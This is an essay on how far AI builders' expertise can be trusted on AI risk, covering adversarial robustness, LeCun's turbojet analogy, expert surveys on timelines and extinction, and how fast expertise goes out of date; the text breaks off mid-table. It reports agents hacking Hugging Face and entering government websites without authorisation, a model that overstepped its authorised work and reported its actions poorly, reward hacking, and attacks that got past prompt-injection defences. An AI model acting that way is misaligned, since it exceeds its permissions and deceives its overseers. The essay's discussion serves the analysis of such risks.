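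Attackers can raise an assistant's failure rate without changing the assistant or its benchmark score. Take the assistant that responds harmfully to one ordinary request in a million. If an attacker discovers what triggers the harm, and one request in 10,000 now comes from people using that discovery, the failure rate is about 100 times as high.

With AI, the opponent may be a criminal, or it may be the system itself, searching for gaps in its restrictions while pursuing a goal. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes, and he told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. He was arguing that such incidents are "totally preventable", but if he is right about the laboratories, some of the people building the most capable systems are weak in the branch of engineering that specialises in worst cases. That is a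 reason to give their reassurances less weight.

Other builders have worked on worst cases for years. Researchers discovered in 2013 that tiny changes to a picture, invisible to a person, could make a network misclassify it. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT trained networks to withstand such changes by minimising

average over pictures of [max ℓ(x + δ), over every small change δ]

The new training still averages over pictures, as any benchmark does, but for each picture the network must cope with the most damaging change an attacker can find. A network trained in the usual way got about 95% of ordinary pictures right, but fewer than 4% of pictures altered to fool it. With the new training, the figures were about 87% and 46%, so a builder who compared only scores on ordinary pictures would have rejected the safer network.

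Language models have the same problem. In 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against hostile prompts. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr's team tailored its attacks to each defence and got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. The inventors and the attackers were all builders, but the attackers specialised in finding flaws. Working on AI had not by itself taught the inventors to search hard enough for flaws in their own work.

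Making benchmarks adversarial does not fully solve the problem either. In a dynamic benchmark, people repeatedly collect examples that the current model gets wrong and then train the next model on them. Hardt's group has proved that progress can stall after a few rounds, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

### LeCun's jet engine

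LeCun thinks that people who start from the worst case have misunderstood how engineers make things safe. In June 2023, he compared them to someone asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe (Fortune, 2023). Nobody could have answered, because the turbojet did not exist yet, but engineers later made it extremely reliable. He expects AI to become safe in the same way, through "iterative refinement" (*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*).

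In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun said that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing one that doesn't takes expertise. Nobody would build the first transatlantic jet and fill it with a thousand passengers without testing it, so he sees no reason to assume that builders will switch on a superintelligent machine without testing it. He thinks the engineering work of making such a machine safe has not begun, because there is no good design for one.

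This argument is serious because knowing a design tells people which worst cases to prepare for. Before a new jet engine can carry passengers, its maker must break off a fan blade at full speed and show that the casing contains the pieces. Engineers could devise that test only because they knew the engine would have blades. By contrast, someone who imagines a superintelligence with no particular design in mind can give it whatever ability it needs to defeat each proposed safeguard. No engineer could answer that worry, so it is of little use in deciding what to build.

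The history of aviation is less comforting than LeCun suggests. TIME's editors added a note to the interview saying that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error behind today's safety record. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air because metal fatigue had cracked their cabins. The manufacturer had tested a section of cabin through many more pressure cycles than either aircraft had flown. But engineers had earlier put that section under unusually high pressure, which made it more resistant to fatigue than the cabins in service, so the test overestimated how long those cabins would last.

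Investigators recovered the wreckage, found the cause and changed how engineers design cabins. This kind of refinement works when people survive a failure and can study it. Hinton fears a failure that leaves no second chance. *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, a reply to LeCun, says the disagreement is about how much warning people will get before AI becomes dangerous and how reliably companies such as Meta would stop if they could not make it safe. The author thinks technical experts should concentrate on how much warning there will be. Builders know more than most people about whether small failures usually come before large ones in AI systems, but their knowledge comes mostly from systems much weaker than the ones at issue.

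LeCun also proposes to hard-wire objectives into a system so that it cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails. He told TIME that writing the guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people, and not as hard as others claim. A security engineer would answer that people often find loopholes in laws, and that a more intelligent system might find more.

### The model that OpenAI held back

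Companies have begun to plan for some worst cases. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one requires. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on September 1 that its Astra model had become the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, OpenAI wrote, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework therefore required stronger safeguards during development and before release. Such a threshold concerns the most harm a model could do rather than its average score.

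Later that month OpenAI shelved a model because of its internal tests. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October, until researchers raised concerns during testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it kept to the work users had authorised, and the other tested how it reported what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model tended to go beyond its task without asking for further directions.

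The decision is good evidence that at least one company will act on a warning. Jordan suspects that AI companies talk about danger to attract attention, but withholding a finished model is an expensive way to attract attention. OpenAI also had other reasons to look responsible. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump. The week before, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation.

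The case also gives some support to both of Steinhardt's camps. Pursuing a task past the limits people set is a mild version of the behavior the philosophers had imagined, and engineers detected it by testing a real model.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised OpenAI's choice but argued that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and wrote that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants. Nuclear plant operators must analyse possible accidents before they start a reactor, so following Robinson's comparison would require more foresight from laboratories than following LeCun's.

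OpenAI's tests compared GPT-6.1 Astra with an older model, which is the kind of comparison benchmarks do best. They showed that the new model was worse in two respects, which was reason enough to hold it back. A better score than its predecessor's would have proved much less, because an improved model can still be dangerous. For this reason, *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* objects to the favourable results OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra. It argues that figures from simulated everyday tasks cannot support broad claims about a model's alignment.

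Finding a flaw in a model can be much stronger evidence than finding none, as likelihood ratios show. If half of all new models have a dangerous flaw, testers might detect it in 60% of those models and raise a false alarm about 5% of the others. A reported flaw then has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.05, or 12, and raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 50% to about 92%. If the testers report nothing, the ratio is 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, and the chance falls only to about 30%. If they could detect 95% of flaws, it would fall to 5%. How much weight a builder's reassurance deserves therefore depends heavily on how hard skilled people tried to break the system, which a benchmark score doesn't measure.

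## How quickly does hands-on expertise go out of date?

Many of the skills builders use to test AI in 2026 apply to large language models, which nobody was building fifteen years earlier. The field's main method has changed four times since the 1970s, and each time builders had to discard part of what they knew.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. Researchers build in their own knowledge because it helps straight away. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and methods that make better use of it eventually win. If the same money buys twice as much computation every two years, it buys 32 times as much after ten. A researcher can therefore be right about what works this year and still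 be developing an approach that later methods will overtake.

Chess is one of his examples. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. They objected that people do not play chess that way. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves.

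### Four changes of method

Early AI researchers wrote rules by hand. In the 1970s, DARPA sponsored a competition in speech recognition, and many entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton recalls that they lost to statistical methods based on hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states, each producing certain sounds with certain probabilities. Skill in turning phonetics into rules lost most of its value, but skill in designing search algorithms did not, because a program still had to search through possible sentences for the most probable one.

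In computer vision, specialists in statistical learning designed "features", measurements that describe distinctive patches of a picture, and a fairly simple algorithm learned from those. After 2012, deep networks learned their own features, and hand-designed ones fell out of use. Researchers still test models on examples left out of their training, and they still use some of the older measures. Speech researchers introduced perplexity in the 1970s, and Meta's team used it to evaluate OPT-175B.

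Deep learning specialists then became good at building a separate network for each task, such as translating a sentence or deciding whether a review is favourable. Large language models made much of this work unnecessary, because one model could do many tasks from written instructions. But knowing how to train a network and find out why it is failing became more valuable.

The latest change is that developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length and act as agents. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the first results that convinced him reasoning models would scale came in mid-2023. Until then, people often got better answers by adding a phrase such as "let's think step by step" to a request, but a model trained to reason hardly needs the phrase. It is still useful to be suspicious of high scores, because a model that learns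 from rewards may find a way to get them without doing the task.

Most of the knowledge that was superseded in Sutton's examples was about chess, speech or pictures, not about training networks. Today's builders specialise in turning computation into performance, so his lesson threatens them less than it did the phonetics experts of the 1970s. But much of what builders know about doing this applies to only one method.

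### The week after ChatGPT

The most abrupt of these changes was in natural language processing (NLP). Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers about it.

In 2017 a team at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Ray Mooney, who directs an AI laboratory at the University of Texas, thought it was conceptually the wrong way to process language. He told Quanta that he had not realised what such a model could do with enough data. A team that included Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, considered looking into transformers but decided they were a passing fashion.

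OpenAI released GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large as its predecessor, in June 2020. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on the topics of his recent students' dissertations and thought he could now reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years. Christopher Potts of Stanford gave it logic questions, intending to show his colleagues that it was only a "party trick", but had to admit to them that it was much more.

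Iz Beltagy, of the Allen Institute for AI, said that many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared in a day when ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. At a leading NLP conference the next week, people asked whether there would be another. Nazneen Rajani, who worked at Hugging Face, said that the company dismissed some of its researchers and that her manager advised her to choose between pre-training and post-training if she wanted to stay.

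Sam Bowman, then at New York University and now at Anthropic, was less surprised. He had been checking the results that other researchers submitted to a leaderboard, and noticed that more and more of the improvement came from old or simple ideas applied on a larger scale. Bowman needed to know the field well to recognise an old idea, but he could see the trend in other people's results without training the models himself.

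*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed NLP researchers in May and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT. Its results therefore don't depend on memory, which may make past opinions seem wiser or more foolish than they were. Only 17% agreed that existing techniques, given as much computing power and data as could become available this century, would solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, respondents had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree, the largest such error in the survey. Half thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and 51% thought that some would require strong assumptions designed by experts.

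The other 83% may still have foreseen something like ChatGPT, since a researcher could doubt that scaling would solve every important problem and still expect it to solve many. The answers about linguistic structure are more revealing. Half the respondents expected this traditional part of their expertise to remain necessary, and the leading language models have since made great progress without it.

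The survey's results cover 327 active researchers, about 5% of those eligible, and 73% of them worked in universities. The people scaling up models were mostly in companies, and Bowman told Quanta that academic NLP researchers regarded them as outsiders. Both groups were builders, but someone looking for an expert on language and computers in 2022 might well have chosen a professor with decades of experience over a newcomer with more relevant experience. Asking one respondent what the whole field thought would not have helped much either. The few who were completely confident in their guesses about colleagues' views made the largest errors on average, though the differences between confidence levels were small.

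Some older skills survived. In late 2023 Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, showed that the latest GPT models, which seemed good at multiplication, suddenly became much worse at it with three- or four-digit numbers. Julie Kallini, who began her doctorate at Stanford that year, made sure she knew the fundamentals of machine learning instead of specialising only in language models. Anna Rogers, of the IT University of Copenhagen, does not think the underlying principle changed. She said that since about 2013 researchers had trained systems on large amounts of text in the hope that what the systems learned would help with other tasks.

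### After a star scientist dies

Experts may also slow a change down. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this idea in the life sciences. It compared the narrow subfields of 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, while still active in research, with similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

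After a star died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison. Scientists who had never published with the star published 8.6% more, and after five years their extra papers fully made up for the loss. Many were newcomers from other fields who drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

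The newcomers evidently had something to contribute but had stayed away while the star was alive. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars used their influence over funding or journals to keep people out. The prospect of challenging someone so eminent seems to have been enough to deter newcomers. So when a field's leading figures agree, part of the reason may be that people with other ideas have gone elsewhere.

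This is only indirect evidence about AI. Azoulay and colleagues studied ordinary progress within an accepted framework, and note that earlier research found little evidence that established scientists are slower to accept a paradigm shift. They also warn against applying their results to fields where scientists collaborate differently. In NLP, the established professors were alive and publishing when GPT-3 appeared, but OpenAI had its own money and did not need their approval. The years when most researchers abandoned neural networks fit the pattern better, because those who persisted depended more on their colleagues for funding and publication.

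### A sixteenth after twenty years

A simple model shows how quickly these losses could add up. Let s be the share of practical knowledge that survives each change of method, T the number of years between changes, and t the number of years that have passed. Then

share still useful = s^(t/T)

If half of hands-on expertise survives each change and changes come every five years, (1/2)^4, or one sixteenth, is left after 20 years. If 80% survives each change, about 41% is left. If half survives but changes come every three years, roughly the time between GPT-3 and the results that convinced Pachocki, only about 1% is left. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how much expertise survives each change.

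The model applies to someone who stopped training networks 20 years ago. It also applies to an up-to-date builder forecasting 20 years ahead, because the forecast can draw only on what the builder knows today. It doesn't apply to the future skill of builders who keep working, since they replace the expertise they lose and can be as skilled in 2046 as they are now.

The model may be too gloomy because some knowledge hardly ages. Builders still use calculus to work out how to adjust a network's weights, they still need to repeat an experiment before trusting a small improvement, and they can still learn from remembering why an earlier method disappointed people. Imagine that 40% of a builder's knowledge is permanent and that only a sixth of the rest survives each change. After one change, the share left is

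0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5

That is the same loss as before, but after four changes about 40% is left instead of 6%. So seeing builders lose half their knowledge in one change would not show how much they will keep in the long run.

Knowledge can also regain its value. Neural networks came back into favour after years of neglect, and reinforcement learning, Sutton's speciality for decades, is now central to training language models.

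In another respect, the model is too optimistic, because it leaves out the harm that outdated knowledge can do. Mooney underrated the transformer because of his ideas about how language works, while someone without those ideas might have judged it by its scores. The knowledge that lasts, such as calculus and how to run a careful experiment, is also the least special to builders, since physicists and statisticians have it too. Builders' views deserve special weight mainly because builders know things other people don't, and much of that knowledge is about current methods.

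### When agents do the hands-on work

AI agents are changing who gets practical experience. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and by 2025 had begun using agents that could write and edit entire files.

OpenAI measured how well agents do such work in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not explain all of the increase.

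Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. When Meta trained OPT-175B, its engineers had to monitor the training curves themselves. In an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI noted that fewer researchers were coming to the sessions where colleagues helped them troubleshoot experiments, and one team had stopped holding them. Some debugging skills are therefore losing value.

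Skill at choosing what to work on has held its value better. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI insists people are "still central to AI development". In September the company wrote that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

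This advantage may not last either. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports interviews in which OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

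Delegation also changes what builders learn. A researcher whose agents repair every failed run will get less of the experience that taught earlier builders to tell whether a failure came from a mistake or a limit, but can test more ideas. In October, OpenAI's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. Researchers who supervise agents also see how agents misunderstand or overstep instructions, which bears more directly on the risks of AI than knowing how to set a learning rate.

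Someone still has to notice when an agent's work is wrong. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT. On average, they followed up on its output after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when a request called for more expertise. Today's senior builders learned to do the work themselves before they had to check it, but it is not clear how their successors will learn.

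### If language models are overtaken

LeCun and Sutton both expect another change of method. LeCun favors world models. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. He expects systems that keep learning from their own experience to overtake language models. He had already written in *The Bitter Lesson* that AI agents should "discover like we can", not contain what people have discovered. A model trained on human writing contains a great deal of that. The Decoder reports that a growing number of researchers consider language models a dead end and want new designs.

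However, language models are also one of the most successful examples of a general method that improves with more computation, so many people cite Sutton's essay in support of them. Companies now train them partly by reinforcement learning, so the models learn from the results of their own attempts as well as from human text. The field might therefore move a long way towards what Sutton wants without abandoning language models. Both critics have a stake in the question, since LeCun runs a company based on the alternative and Sutton has spent a career on learning from experience.

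If they are right, experience with language models could lead builders to expect too much or too little of future AI. Builders who have watched scaling laws hold for years may expect similar curves from a system that learns differently. Others who know the typical mistakes of language models may take those mistakes for limits of AI in general.

A listener can allow for this by splitting a forecast in two. Take the prediction that AI will do nearly all office work by 2040. Say the listener sees a 60% chance that today's methods will still dominate then, a builder puts the chance of the prediction coming true in that case at 70%, and the listener guesses 40% if another method takes over. The overall probability is

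0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%

If the builder raises their estimate by 20 percentage points, to 90%, the listener's estimate rises by only 12 points, to 70%, because the builder's experience covers only the first case.

A change of method could make powerful AI arrive later or sooner. It might arrive later if language models stalled and researchers needed years to find a replacement. But companies also switch when something new works better, which could speed things up. Many NLP researchers were shocked by how soon GPT-3 and ChatGPT could do the work they had been planning to spend years on.

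## Do builders agree with one another about timelines and risk?

The listener in the office-work example relied on one builder's estimate, but another builder might have given a very different one. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed more AI researchers about the future than anyone had before. In October 2023 they emailed people who had published the year before at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The emails reached 18,459 people, and 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

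A low response rate can skew a survey if people with unusual views are keener to reply. Grace and colleagues therefore offered $50 for taking part, kept the invitation vague, and compared the public profiles of 369 people who replied with those of 589 who did not. The groups were fairly similar, but people working in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied as among those who did not, so the results describe university researchers better than company staff. Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI might arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the survey, but many of the answers were probably first guesses.

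The answers also predate reasoning models. Grace, who leads the survey for the research group AI Impacts, wrote in the group's October 2025 *FAQ* that she had run another round in 2024 and that its results were "coming soon".

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Some respondents forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Others forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast was much later, with a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Both groups were forecasting when this would be feasible, not when employers would adopt the machines.

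Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, or very nearly. Yet the two dates are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups can't explain the gap. It was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the one about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before people answered the one about jobs, they had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, which may have reminded them of obstacles.

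Even for a single milestone, forecasts depended on how the question was asked. Some people named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of beating humans at every task. Others gave the chance that this would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their forecast was twice as far away as the first group's. Grace and colleagues also made a rough projection from respondents' estimates of the progress in their own area of AI. For example, if an area had covered 40% of the distance to human level in ten years, it would need another 15 years at the same speed.

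| Method | Years from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Every task: respondents name the year for a given chance | 17 |
| Every task: respondents give the chance for a given year | 34 |
| Every task: both versions combined | 24 |
| Projection from progress in respondents' own areas (median) | 19 |
| Every occupation: both versions combined | 93 |

Someone with a settled view of when AI will overtake people should give roughly the same answer however the question is worded. These results suggest that many respondents had no such view and worked out an answer on the spot. Asking more people would make the average for each wording more precise, but the averages would still be decades apart.

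Survey results also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a curve to the few points each person gives and then merge the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. Suppose three people put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 95%, 20% and 5%. The mean is 40%, but the median is 20%.

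Changes in the forecasts are more informative than the dates themselves, because Grace and colleagues kept the wording the same and any bias it introduced was presumably present in both surveys. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the predicted date for AI to be able to do all tasks moved 13 years closer, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years closer. Builders saw ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the surveys and evidently concluded that AI was advancing faster than they had thought.

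### How likely is extinction?

Grace and colleagues asked about the worst outcomes in four ways. Nearly all respondents estimated how good or bad human-level AI would be in the long run, with "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" as one option. Each respondent also got one of three questions about the chance of extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
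|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of human-level AI is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. A journalist could accurately report that the typical AI researcher sees a 5% risk, or that the average estimate is 16%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. An earlier version of the paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reports that one in ten respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance.

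The last row of the table reveals another inconsistency. If people go extinct because they cannot control advanced AI, then advances in AI have caused their extinction. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, but respondents gave it a higher probability. The standard deviations were 26 and 23 percentage points, so the standard error of the difference between the means is

√(26²/661 + 23²/1,321) ≈ 1.2 points

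The actual difference is 3.2 points, more than chance would easily produce. Mentioning a loss of control probably brought a particular disaster to mind and made it seem more likely. A builder's estimate of extinction risk therefore depends partly on what the question makes them imagine.

The figures depend much more on who answers than on how the question is worded. The mean estimate is 16%, with a standard deviation of 23 points, so researchers with similar publications range from almost no concern to thinking catastrophe more likely than not. Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% is well within the normal range for the profession, and so is an estimate close to zero. Many individuals are also uncertain, since 64% gave some chance to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome.

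Respondents also disagreed about what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future: 35% chose slower than the current speed, 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster. Most put the risk of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, but 55% thought that people's worries about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

### Where people studied, and how much they had thought about it

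The most experienced researchers' forecasts differ little from everyone else's, which suggests that technical knowledge doesn't determine them. Neither years in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on when people expected human-level AI. For risk, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the share of each group that gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance: 58% of all respondents, 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% of those with at least 20 years in their field. Those with at least 20 years may be wiser, or they may be judging new systems by old ones. Respondents in universities and in industry had the same median estimate of extinction risk, 5%.

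Where builders had studied made a clearer difference. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to beat humans at every task 11 years earlier than everyone else did, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America. Builders on different continents read the same papers and use similar methods, so something other than technical knowledge probably explains part of the gap.

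Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. A table in the paper shows a much wider gap for extremely bad outcomes, but its figures don't fit the survey's totals. Thinking more about the question may lead people to see more danger, but as Grace and colleagues point out, people who are already worried have more reason to think about it.

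### A panel where builders sit beside economists

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict, set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to ask builders and other specialists the same questions repeatedly over three years. Its 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the first results in November 2025, reported only small differences among the four groups, few of them statistically significant. The typical panelist expected much slower progress than the heads of frontier companies did. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, had said in January 2025 that AI would surpass almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

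Tetlock (2026) and his co-authors found similar agreement about the American economy among economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median AI company employee, like the median respondent in every other group, expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year, a little above the 2.0% typical of official and private medium-run forecasts.

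Groups with similar medians can still contain people who disagree strongly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the LEAP panel's predictions of AI scores on a set of hard programming problems. The median forecasts were low, but a quarter of the panel's superforecasters (generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) expected AI to solve at least 60% of the problems by 2030. A person's group is therefore a poor guide to what that person will predict.

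One of LEAP's best-known results shows how easily a question's wording can mislead readers as well as respondents. The institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI outcompeting any human software engineer and independently developing cures for cancer. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that members had instead predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events.

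The two are easy to confuse but can differ a lot. Take an expert who sees a 30% chance of rapid progress and thinks that 70% of the panel would recognise it, while 3% would call any slower progress rapid. This expert should answer

0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 3% ≈ 23%

Two experts could both answer 23% while holding different views about rapid progress. One may think it has a 30% chance of happening, while the other is certain it won't happen but expects 23% of the panel to insist that it did. The institute reworded its announcement after the criticism.

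### Frontier companies and universities

LEAP's results suggest that views differ little between kinds of expert. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found a clearer division. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers, including seven current and four former employees of frontier companies and nine academics. They asked about AI that could contribute meaningfully to developing frontier models and might eventually improve itself without human help.

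Most of the frontier-company researchers saw a fairly clear path to such systems through steady improvement of existing methods. Academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. One doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change the field, because even people can rarely recognise such an idea in advance. There were exceptions, such as a professor who described AI research as an enormous search through possible settings and saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

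The two sides agreed on a good deal. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the possibility that AI could improve itself, and 20 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Fifteen, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether more training will give AI the "taste" that researchers now learn through experience.

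Interviewees offered explanations for the division. One who had worked at a frontier company said that people there had seen one objection to AI progress after another turn out false. Some academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot". But staff at the companies said that their leaders encouraged them to discuss the idea. These discussions may spread good evidence, but they also make colleagues' opinions less independent, so agreement among colleagues is weaker evidence.

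Field and colleagues did not set out to measure how common each view is. They invited 182 people, found ten of the 25 interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations, and chose others because they had written about self-improving AI or presented at related workshops. Seven frontier-company researchers would be too few to measure this even if they had been chosen at random. If all seven had seen a clear path, the true share among all such researchers could still be as low as 65%, since 0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05.

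LEAP's larger panel has a different weakness, which is that few of its industry members work at the companies in question. Only 20 of the 76, or 26%, worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker. Suppose these 20 gave some milestone a 60% chance on average, while the other 56 industry members and all the computer scientists gave it 30%. The industry average would be

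(20 × 60% + 56 × 30%) / 76 ≈ 38%

If frontier staff differed from everyone else by 30 points, the industry group would differ from the computer scientists by only eight. If individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error for comparing two groups of 76 would be nearly ten points, so an eight-point difference would not be statistically significant. LEAP could therefore find no clear difference between industry and academia even if frontier-company researchers held very different views. The 2023 survey has the same problem, because it grouped employees of all kinds of companies together.

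The questions differed as well. An interviewee who sees a clear path to automated research has not said how long it will take to get there, or what the economy will look like in 2030. It is quite possible that frontier-company researchers are more confident than academics about automating their own work but agree with economists about growth.

Field and colleagues also heard that researchers in China were widely sceptical of an intelligence explosion, whereas people educated in Asia gave earlier dates for human-level AI in the 2023 survey. These findings need not conflict. The claim about China rests on the impressions of a few interviewees, many people who studied in Asia now work elsewhere, and someone can expect human-level AI soon without expecting it to improve itself explosively.

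### Can today's methods get there?

Surveys also show disagreement about the path to AGI. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of the respondents, 76% considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

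*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reported a similar result from 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students. Only 27% agreed that existing kinds of machine learning could produce AGI, which the paper defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

Most builders outside the frontier companies therefore seem to doubt that today's methods are enough, but they may still expect AGI soon. A researcher may think that scaling will fail but that somebody will find the missing idea within five years. "Current approaches" is also vague. Some respondents in 2025 may have counted reasoning models as scaled-up versions of earlier models while others did not, so two people who agreed on every technical question could have answered differently.

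### Safety researchers and everyone else

Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading AI conference, and about 10% responded. He asked how strongly they agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages for five of them were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
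| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
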